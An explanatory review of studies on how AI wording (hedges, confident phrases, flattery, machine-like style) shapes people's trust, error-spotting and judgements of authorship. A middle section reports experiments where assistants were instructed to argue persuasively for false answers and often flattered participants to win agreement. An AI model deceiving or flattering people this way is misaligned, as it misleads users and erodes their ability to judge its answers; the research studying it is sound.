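Seeing "I'm not sure, but" in some of the AI's answers made people more accurate, even though the phrase didn't indicate which answers were wrong. An exploratory analysis suggests they accepted fewer wrong answers. They did about as well on answers without the hedge (73.6%) as on answers with it (75.7%), so the hedges may have made them more careful about all of the AI's answers. This caution helped because the AI was wrong half the time. With a more accurate AI, the same caution could lead people to reject more correct answers.

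The two hedges express similar doubt, but only the first-person one had a significant effect on agreement and accuracy. This is weaker evidence that exact wording matters than it may seem, because the two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the AI.

### Overlooked errors

People may check a confident explanation less carefully without reporting more trust in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation that justified a moral judgment about a picture and a short description. Some explanations were sound. The researchers had altered the others to leave out a necessary step, contradict themselves or include an invented detail.

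They also varied the tone by swapping individual words. Confident versions used phrases such as "definitely", "obvious" and "without doubt", and hedged versions used "might", "perhaps" and the like. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
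| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

The researchers estimated that a confident tone lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone. Tone had no significant effect on agreement or trust, so a survey that measured only trust would have missed the effect on error reporting.

The percentages in the table seem to include people who read sound explanations, since people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But tone had its largest effect when an explanation was missing a step, where reporting an error was correct.

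Participants in Park and colleagues' study noticed 39% of missing steps, compared with 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details. Missing steps were also the most common error in unaltered explanations from six models. If a model writes "clearly" where a reason should be, readers are already likely to miss the gap, and the word may make them even more likely to miss it. The study did not test whether models use certainty phrases more often where a step is missing.

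Participants trusted the model less when they noticed an error in its reasoning. They gave it an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 from those who overlooked an error and 3.23 from those who had read sound reasoning.

Records of real conversations show a weaker link between wording and checking. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges with chatbots, using a language model to label users' replies as accepting an answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it ("The notice says Monday"). When an answer made a checkable claim, 28.7% of users' replies checked or challenged it.

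Biswas and Lin studied 11 features, including certainty phrases. Only hedging was associated more with checking than with challenging, and the difference was small. The records don't include which answers were right or whether users looked elsewhere, so they can't show whether hedges led to useful checks.

### Learning to read a misleading signal

Participants in these experiments got no feedback on which answers were right as they went along, so they had little chance to learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people that chance. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and stated its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct.

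The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every group, but the meaning of its confidence differed. The last two columns of the table show how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
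| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. By then they were judging it about as well as other participants judged the standard AI. The exaggerated confidence did little lasting harm, because the AI was still more likely to be right when it expressed more confidence.

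The reversed signal was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted participants as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. This group included 44% of the participants with the reversed signal, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Real models can also produce reversed signals. On one set of science questions, for example, GPT-4o's answers with "I think" were more accurate than those with "very likely".

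### How trust changes after one mistake

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers used a model with two quantities that change after every answer. It works with log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 90% has log-odds of about 2.20. The main equation is:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence

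Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is the weight the person gives to its stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI's percentages at face value. Someone with w = 0 ignores them, and someone with a negative w trusts the AI less when it states higher confidence.

After each answer, the person compares the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with the perceived accuracy, and adjusts both quantities:

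prediction error = outcome − perceived accuracy

new b = old b + learning rate × prediction error

new w = old w + learning rate × prediction error × log-odds of stated confidence

On average, participants started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. If the AI states 90% confidence, which is 2.20 in log-odds, the person's log-odds that the answer is right are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20, or about 2.12. That is an 89% chance. If the answer turns out to be wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With a learning rate of 0.18 for both b and w, b falls to 0.44 and w falls to 0.34. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the person's log-odds are about 1.18, a 76.5% chance that the answer is right.

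That single mistake also changes how the person reads other levels of confidence:

| AI's stated confidence | Trust before the mistake | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 43% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% |
| 90% | 89% | 76.5% |

Trust in answers with 10% confidence rises because the person now gives less weight to the percentage, whether it is high or low.

The learning rate of 0.18 is only an illustration. Li and Steyvers centred their assumptions on it before fitting the model to the data, and the fitted rates varied widely. With the overconfident AI, the rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b (baseline trust) and 0.05 for w (the weight given to the AI's confidence). At those rates, the same mistake would lower trust at 90% confidence to 82%, mostly by reducing b. After right answers, the rate for w was 0.55, so participants gave more weight to the AI's confidence when a confident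 answer proved correct.

Over the 50 trials, these participants' average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so their trust in answers the overconfident AI gave with 50% confidence fell from 65% to 13%. This was sensible, because almost all of those answers were wrong.

The model also suggests that the 44% who failed to learn the reversed signal had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not begun to treat it as a bad one. Their average w ended at 0.01. Participants who learned the signal ended with an average of −2.15, which means they trusted confident answers less. If a phrase is equally common in right and wrong answers, readers should learn to give it a weight of zero.

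Li and Steyvers made learning much easier than it would be in ordinary use. Participants got feedback within seconds and had only one number to attend to. That number was an almost perfect signal once they knew how to read it, with an AUROC above 0.99. In research on models' actual wording, the AUROC is usually between 0.5 and 0.8, so a reader would see many more exceptions to any rule.

### An assistant that is always wrong

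*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested learning in conversations. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The assistant had instructions to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false.

The third of their four experiments, with 420 students, was the hardest test for the assistant. For the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. The fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly and felt especially sure about, with average confidence of 95%. Both assistants then argued for the wrong answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each question and others did not. Some had a conversation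 with GPT-4.5, while others saw only a one-line hint with no argument. The table shows how often participants adopted the wrong answer to the fifth question:

| Assistant's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people became much more wary of the unhelpful assistant. Without feedback, it still persuaded 48% of them to give up a correct answer after it had been wrong four times. The helpful assistant persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

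Feedback also had a drawback. People who had seen the helpful assistant be right four times followed it 67% of the time when it was wrong. Learning that the assistant was reliable didn't help them recognise its bad arguments.

Overall, conversations were more persuasive than hints, at 42% compared with 17%. This doesn't show that phrasing made the difference, because the conversations also contained reasons, calculations and invented facts. The assistant's record mattered for hints as well, which suggests people can learn how reliable a source is without paying attention to its style.

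Trust started high and fell only when people saw mistakes. In the first experiment, all participants received feedback. When the unhelpful assistant disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% on the first question and 35% on the fourth. In the second experiment, nobody received feedback, and persuasion rates showed no clear trend. Participants rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but on the last question it persuaded them almost as often (89% compared with 90%). People may suspect that a model is unreliable and still follow its advice.

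Knowing the subject gave people some protection against false arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled the experiments and estimated that participants who were 90% sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points less likely to accept a false argument than a true one. For participants who were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and they may not learn for months, if ever, whether its advice was good. They will seldom get the quick corrections that also help jurors learn when a confident witness is unreliable.

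A good record helped AI advisers more than human ones. In the fourth experiment, which gave everyone feedback, a version of GPT-5 that had been right on all four earlier questions persuaded 90% of participants on the last one, compared with 55% for a version that had been right on only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Flattery and "I get why you'd think that"

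Jones and colleagues had a language model label 14 features in 3,563 conversations to see which kinds of wording went with successful persuasion. The assistant's odds of success were 1.55 times as high when it flattered the participant, or 1.83 times as high after the researchers adjusted for the other features.

An assistant might flatter people because they have already started to agree with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at flattery in the assistant's first message and adjusted for features of the participant's opening message, including any disagreement. Flattery was then associated with 2.49 times the odds of success, but this is still a correlation because the researchers did not assign flattery at random. Assistants also don't need flattery to be persuasive. GPT-5 flattered participants in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions,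 and still persuaded most of them.

Assistants were slightly more likely to acknowledge the participant's view, with stock wording such as "I get why you'd think that, but...", when they argued for a false answer than when they argued for a true one. The odds were 1.68 times as high. Such acknowledgments appeared in 52% of all conversations, so if true and false arguments were equally common, the rates were roughly 58% for false arguments and 45% for true ones. Seeing an acknowledgment would then multiply the odds that the assistant was arguing for a false answer by only about 1.3.

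Even that weak warning may not apply to ordinary mistakes, because these assistants had instructions to defend false answers. The frame didn't seem to help them. Assistants that used it succeeded less often, probably because they used it when participants resisted. The link between the frame and lower success was no longer significant after adjustment for participants' objections and the other features.

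### Could people learn to discount a verbal tic?

Neither line of research shows people learning to discount a phrase. Li and Steyvers used percentages instead of phrases. Jones and colleagues varied how often the assistant was right, so a participant could learn to distrust it without noticing its habitual wording.

The learning model suggests that a very common phrase would be especially hard to learn about. Suppose we replace the AI's stated confidence with a simple marker that is 1 when an answer contains "genuinely" and 0 when it doesn't:

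log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × marker

If the word appears in half of a model's answers, the reader's w changes only after those answers. With enough feedback, the reader can learn that answers with and without the word are equally accurate, and w will settle near zero.

If "genuinely" appears in every answer, b and w always change together. For example, a hypothetical reader who starts with b = 0.60 and w = 0.50 gives answers with the word a 75% chance of being right and would give answers without it 65%. The model is right 80% of the time. If b and w have the same learning rate, feedback raises both equally until the reader's trust averages about 80%, at b = 0.74 and w = 0.64.

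The reader now judges this model correctly but gives the word more weight than before, although it predicts nothing. The reader would start with only 68% trust in another model that doesn't use the word. If the first model had been less accurate than the reader expected, the reader would instead have put part of the blame on the word. Some users may have come to distrust "genuinely" in this way after disappointing experiences with a model that used it constantly.

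Researchers could adapt Li and Steyvers' experiment to test whether readers learn to discount a phrase. Participants would read real answers, judge whether each was right, and get feedback. For some participants, the phrase would appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and for others, equally often in both. Everyone would then judge new answers with and without the phrase. The experiment should test both a well-known tic and an unfamiliar phrase, because readers may mark down an answer containing a tic just for sounding machine-written.

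Fifty trials would probably be enough to detect a link between the phrase and errors only if the researchers made that link very strong. A link as weak as those in ordinary use could take thousands of answers to detect, and few users will check that many.

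## Do readers mark down text that sounds machine-written, and are they right to?

Readers give lower marks to writing they believe came from a machine, but most are poor at recognising machine writing, and those who don't suspect AI was used often prefer it. Marking it down is partly justified, because polished wording has become a less reliable sign of a research paper's quality now that authors use AI. But readers can't infer much about whether a particular claim is true from the fact that AI wrote the text.

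Readers can mark down text containing a phrase such as "it's not X, it's Y" for two reasons. Some have checked many answers and found more mistakes in those with the phrase, though few people get the quick feedback needed to learn this. Others, without checking, take the phrase as a sign of AI authorship and think less of anything AI wrote. They are right only if the phrase does indicate AI authorship and AI-written text is in fact worse.

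Someone who asks ChatGPT a question already knows that a machine wrote the answer. They learn nothing new about the author from a tic, so marking the answer down for sounding like AI would count the same fact twice. Suspecting that a machine wrote a text can be informative only when the reader doesn't know whether one did, as with essays, emails, book reviews and research papers.

### Who can recognise machine writing

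Some people are very good at this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read magazine and newspaper articles alongside AI articles with the same titles. In the first batch of 60, half of them by GPT-4o, experience with AI writing made a large difference:

| Readers | AI articles recognised | Human articles wrongly called AI |
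|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never wrote with AI | 57% | about 52% |
| Five who often wrote with AI | 93% | about 4% |

The inexperienced readers were nearly as confident as the experienced ones (4.0 compared with 4.4 on a five-point scale). If 10% of a magazine's articles were AI-written, an article that an experienced reader suspected would have about a 72% chance of being AI-written, while one that an inexperienced reader suspected would have only an 11% chance.

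The five experienced readers then judged 300 articles, including some by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. When explaining their decisions, they mentioned vocabulary such as "testament" and "crucial" 53% of the time and sentence structure 36% of the time. They also noticed invented quotations that all sounded alike and a lack of surprising ideas. The reader who relied most on typical AI words most often mistook human articles for AI, doing so for 12% of them overall and 30% in the batch with Claude's articles. That is one person's record, but it suggests that relying on a list of phrases works less well than drawing on broader experience.

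Most readers have less of that experience. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news text written by six families of models and concluded that people could not tell it from human writing.

People also disagree about what machine writing sounds like. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) surveyed students in Vermont and analysed 11,882 warnings that Wikipedia editors placed on pages they believed contained AI text. Over 90% of the students said they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something. But some recognised it by flowery words and others by plain ones, and some by errors and others by the lack of them. The students complained that AI sounds neutral and unemotional, while the editors complained that it sounds promotional and too enthusiastic.

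Morgenstern and colleagues argue that both groups were reacting to a tone that didn't fit the setting. People expect feeling from friends and neutrality from an encyclopedia, and the wrong tone makes them think of AI. A reader can therefore correctly notice that the tone is wrong but still be mistaken about who wrote the text.

### What suspicion does to a rating

Researchers who want to isolate the effect of believing that AI wrote a text have to keep the text the same and change only the belief. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, did this with 261 people in Japan. Participants read texts such as a thank-you letter, a news report or a passage from a novel, and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited a certain share of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences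 and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had actually written every text, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random.

Participants rated the author as less trustworthy, competent, caring and likable the more of the text they believed came from AI. On a scale from −18 to 18, trustworthiness fell by 2.0 points more for personal letters than for descriptive texts such as news reports, while competence fell by 1.9 points less. So readers of the letters seem to have objected mainly to a lack of sincerity, which has little to do with whether the writing was accurate.

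Many participants justified their new ratings by citing the style. In 132 comments, they called the text mechanical, cold, unnatural or something similar, although they had read the same words before the disclosure. One participant who was told that a wholly AI-written report contained no AI text praised its author as "very intelligent, capable, and sincere". Readers who find an AI tic irritating may therefore be reacting partly to what they believe about its source.

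*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) tested whether wording alone could lead readers to mark text down. Across three experiments, 940 people judged press releases supposedly written by freelancers. People had written all of the releases, but the researchers edited three sentences in half of them to sound more like AI. For example, "Meet friendly villagers" became "Encounter affable villagers".

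The edits clearly raised suspicion in two of the experiments, and in the third mainly when the freelancer appeared to be a man. Participants who thought a person had written the release rated their willingness to hire the freelancer at roughly 75 out of 100, compared with about 40 among those who strongly suspected AI.

That gap probably overstates the effect of suspicion. The researchers asked participants to look out for AI, and someone who found a press release dull may have suspected AI for that reason. In one experiment, the edited versions also got lower quality ratings after the researchers adjusted for suspicion, so the edits may have made the writing itself worse.

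Book reviews show how a poor opinion of a text can lead readers to suspect that AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. Only 38 (4.4%) seemed to accuse the book of being AI-written, but the figure was 35% for books about generative AI. The accusing reviews complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviews did (standardised difference of 0.90).

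Among reviews in which readers complained strongly that a book was shallow, 13% also blamed AI if the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% if it was about gardening, history or self-help. Two of the books said to be AI-generated came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some reviewers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean "formulaic".

### Readers who suspect nothing

When readers don't suspect AI use, AI wording often improves their opinion of the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had British adults write paragraphs about political questions, then edit an AI version until it expressed their view. Other people, who were told nothing about AI, rated the paragraphs. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, and their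 writers 7.8 points more confident.

Readers also acted on this impression when money was at stake. In a later experiment, 802 people decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author, who might return some of it with a profit. On average, they entrusted 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted.

Experts can also prefer AI-polished text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 language-processing researchers to compare passages from papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. On average, the researchers found the polished versions clearer, more exciting and about equally trustworthy. But the five researchers interviewed afterwards were mostly negative about AI writing.

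These results fit with the penalties if a phrase affects a rating in two ways:

change in rating = direct effect of the wording + (rise in the chance of suspicion × effect of suspicion)

Suppose AI polish adds 5 points to a rating and suspicion of AI use subtracts 20. If the polish makes an inexperienced reader 15 percentage points more likely to suspect AI, the average change is 5 − 0.15 × 20, a gain of 2 points. If it makes an experienced reader 60 percentage points more likely to suspect AI, the average change is a loss of 7 points. The loss for experienced readers may be smaller than this, because Nakano and colleagues found that people who rated their own AI literacy highly penalised AI use less.

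### Is the lower rating deserved?

The best evidence that readers should adjust how they judge polished prose comes from science. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post before peer review. They estimated which ones had AI help by comparing the words in each abstract with those in older human abstracts and in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. They then measured how complex the writing was, using the Flesch formula in reverse:

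reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

A lower reading-ease score counts as greater complexity. In a 20-word sentence, replacing "use" with "utilize" adds two syllables and lowers the score by about 8.5 points, although the meaning stays the same.

Among papers without AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers with AI help, those with more complex writing were less likely to. The same reversal appeared in all three preprint collections and in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. It also appeared when the researchers measured promotional language instead of complexity.

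A signal of quality works when it costs more to people who lack the quality. Before AI, precise and elaborate prose took time and a command of the subject, so careful researchers produced it more often. Now anyone can have it in seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all papers come from careful authors and half from careless ones:

| Situation | Careful authors with polished prose | Careless authors with polished prose | Chance that a polished paper is careful work |
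|---|---|---|---|
| Polish takes effort | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| AI makes polish cheap | 85% | 75% | 53% |
| Careful authors also tone down the AI's wording | 60% | 80% | 43% |

Once anyone can easily produce polished prose with AI, polish is nearly useless as a sign of careful work. It becomes a sign of careless work only if careless authors also keep more of the AI's polish than careful ones do. That is plausible, because an author who doesn't check the AI's claims may not revise its sentences either.

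Kusumegi and colleagues didn't assign authors to use AI, so other differences between authors could explain the reversal. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, because reviewers who recognised AI wording may have marked a paper down for it. The papers date from June 2024 or earlier, and the reversal concerns long words, long sentences and promotional language, which overlap only partly with verbal tics. Within those limits, the finding justifies giving less credit for polish, but not assuming that a paper with "delve" in its abstract is wrong.

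There is a little evidence that readers are more likely to suspect AI text when it is false. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake content as machine-made, but only 44.6% of truthful AI text. If half of the AI texts were fake, about 57% of those that readers suspected would be fake. But readers may have suspected AI because the content seemed implausible, in which case the style gave no further evidence that it was false.

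### Who pays for mistaken suspicion

Much of the harm falls on people who write in this style without AI. In Kadoma and colleagues' experiments, participants judged 35% to 42% of the press releases to be AI-generated, depending on the freelancer's apparent gender, race or nationality, and were wrong every time. They suspected freelancers with East Asian names and photos more often than those presented as white Americans (42% compared with 35%), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the edits.

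Even a fairly skilled reader can make many false accusations when AI text is uncommon. In Russell and colleagues' study, a reader who relied on vocabulary recognised 88% of AI articles and mistook 12% of human ones for AI. At those rates, if 10 of 100 students submitted AI essays, that reader would catch about 9 of them and wrongly accuse about 11 others.

The risk grows as words common in AI text enter ordinary writing. Miletić and Falk compared papers on language processing from before and after ChatGPT's release, and found a shift from plain words such as "use", "good" and "then" towards "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently". When GPT-3.5 polished older passages, the frequency of many of the same general words changed in the same direction, which suggests that AI is a cause. Some researchers may also have picked up the words from reading AI text. Suppose models use a word in 40%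 of their texts, and people who never use AI go from using it in 2% of theirs to 10%. The word would then be only 4 times as common in AI text as in theirs, down from 20 times, and so weaker evidence of AI use.

Published lists of tells speed up the decline in how reliably those tells identify AI text. Wikipedia editors maintain a page of signs of AI writing, and a popular free tool called Humanizer uses it to remove the listed patterns from a text. Someone who wants to hide AI use can run the tool, while an honest writer who often uses "crucial" has no reason to. When Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a guide to the signs their experienced readers looked for, four of the five readers still recognised most of its articles as AI-written, but the fifth recognised none.

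Readers can also use the suspicion that a text is machine-written to avoid its argument. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students an exchange in which one person answers a reasonable objection with "this feels very chatgpt". Several students saw this as an attempt to shut the other person down. The researchers also say they watched their own use of dashes and lists of three while writing the paper.

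### Deciding what to read closely

A defender of the habit can reply that readers have little time, and even a weak cue can help them choose what to read closely. Suppose an editor has 200 manuscripts, 40 of them seriously flawed, and can read only 50 closely. A stylistic cue appears in 16 of the flawed manuscripts and 34 of the sound ones. If the editor reads those 50, they will find 16 flawed manuscripts, compared with about 10 in a random selection of 50. With a cue as weak as the readers' suspicions in *Interrupting the Chain*, they would find about 12.

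But if the editor rejected the 50 manuscripts unread, they would lose 34 sound ones and still have 24 flawed ones among the rest. Choosing the wrong manuscripts to read, by contrast, only wastes some time.

It is uncertain how long such cues will stay reliable. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI-written survey answers. The paper calls human perception a reasonable heuristic for now, but says the raters succeeded mostly because few respondents tried to disguise their use of AI.

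Closer reading can turn up better evidence than style. In some of the gardening reviews that Dibia collected, readers reported photographs of the wrong plants and an author who didn't seem to exist. A buyer can check both, and wrong photographs are a good reason to avoid a plant guide, whether a person or a machine wrote it.
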